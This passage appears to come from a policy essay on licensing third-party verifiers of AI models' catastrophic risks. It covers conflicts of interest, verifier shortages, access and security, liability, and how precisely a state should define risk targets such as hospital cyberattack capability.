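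| Regular rotation | Cosy relationships | Each new team must learn the developer's systems again |
| Limits on changing jobs | Auditors who hope to be hired | Fewer experts willing to become auditors |
| The government repeats some tests | Careless or dishonest work | Public examiners with the same skills as the verifiers |

State assignment does the most to reduce the pressure on verifiers to please developers, because a verifier that cannot lose a client has little to fear from failing that client's model. It also removes much of the competition between verifiers, since good ones gain customers only when officials recognise good work and send them more of it. ARI's last phase is a compromise that uses two verifiers, one of them chosen by the developer. That choice preserves some competition, and a large gap between the two verifiers' results would prompt a review.

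The Gujarat experiment supports combining these remedies, since it changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once. California's enacted laws deal with conflicts of interest mainly by prohibiting them, and still let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

Public oversight costs little compared with the sums in the industry. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That version mainly involved keeping records. Assigning verifiers and repeating their tests would cost much more, because the state would need people who could run the tests.

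### Too few people who can do the work

ARI says that no healthy market in verification exists today. As a rough illustration, if ten developers each needed two verifiers for each of five areas of risk, there would be 100 examinations a year. If each examination took eight specialists three months, the system would need the equivalent of 200 full-time specialists, while the EU's evaluation unit reportedly has 36 people.

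Verifiers also need access to unreleased models, internal test results and staff. Designation by the state does not give them a right to that access, and SB 813 leaves the terms to their contract with the developer. Placing verifiers inside the laboratories would help, and would let them pick up some of the skill that nobody can write down. But verifiers who work alongside the developer's engineers every day may find it harder to fail their model. Rotating the verifiers would reduce that problem, but their replacements would be less familiar with the laboratory and therefore less useful.

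Giving verifiers access also creates a security risk. A verifier that holds details of unreleased models and their weaknesses is a likely target for thieves, and it will probably have a smaller security budget than the developer. SB 813 makes cybersecurity lapses a factor in deciding whether to suspend a verifier, but the suspension would come after the damage was done.

Legal liability would give verifiers another reason to be careful, but it could also keep them out of the market, since a small organisation could not pay the damages from even one serious attack. ARI would limit their liability at first, while government examiners make the same checks, and restore full liability once the public depends on the verifiers' work. That seems sensible, although insurers may be slow to cover a risk with almost no history.

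ARI would address the shortage by having the government start alone, with special powers to hire and pay experts. This gives up one of the main attractions of private verification, that the government would need less expertise of its own. I think ARI is right, because an agency with no skilled examiners cannot tell a good verifier from one that is merely persuasive. It needs a fair amount of technical knowledge even to license verifiers.

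### Writing the target

Suppose a state sets a target that a model must not materially increase the chance of a major cyberattack on a hospital. One verifier gives the model ten attempts at a simulated hospital network, with its filters on, and passes it because it succeeds only twice. Another gives it 100 attempts with the filters off, on a network that includes old machines, and fails it because it succeeds 40 times. Both can honestly say they applied the target, and a developer free to choose will hire the first.

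The state can narrow the gap by specifying the attacker, the network, the number of attempts and the acceptable success rate. Each addition makes results easier to compare across verifiers and leaves the verifiers less to design. If the state specifies everything, it has written the test, and the verifiers only run it.

Hadfield and Clark complain that existing laws don't say what counts as a harm, how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. A regulatory market for catastrophic risk would face the same problem, because the government would have to define at least the harm and the acceptable level of risk before anyone could judge a verifier. Their examples of fraud and road accidents are easier because those harms are familiar and frequent.

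Still, the split makes better use of dispersed knowledge in one respect. Several verifiers can try different methods, much as Hayek thought competing firms discover things that no planner would. A verifier with several clients can also compare their failures. The gain is largest if verifiers share what they learn with others. Under SB 813, a verifier must send the state a yearly summary of its methods but need not report its findings. ARI would use the combined findings of examinations to develop the next round of standards, so that a poor first target could improve with use.

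With private verifiers, the state would still have to collect what hospitals, police and intelligence agencies know, and decide how much danger patients should bear.
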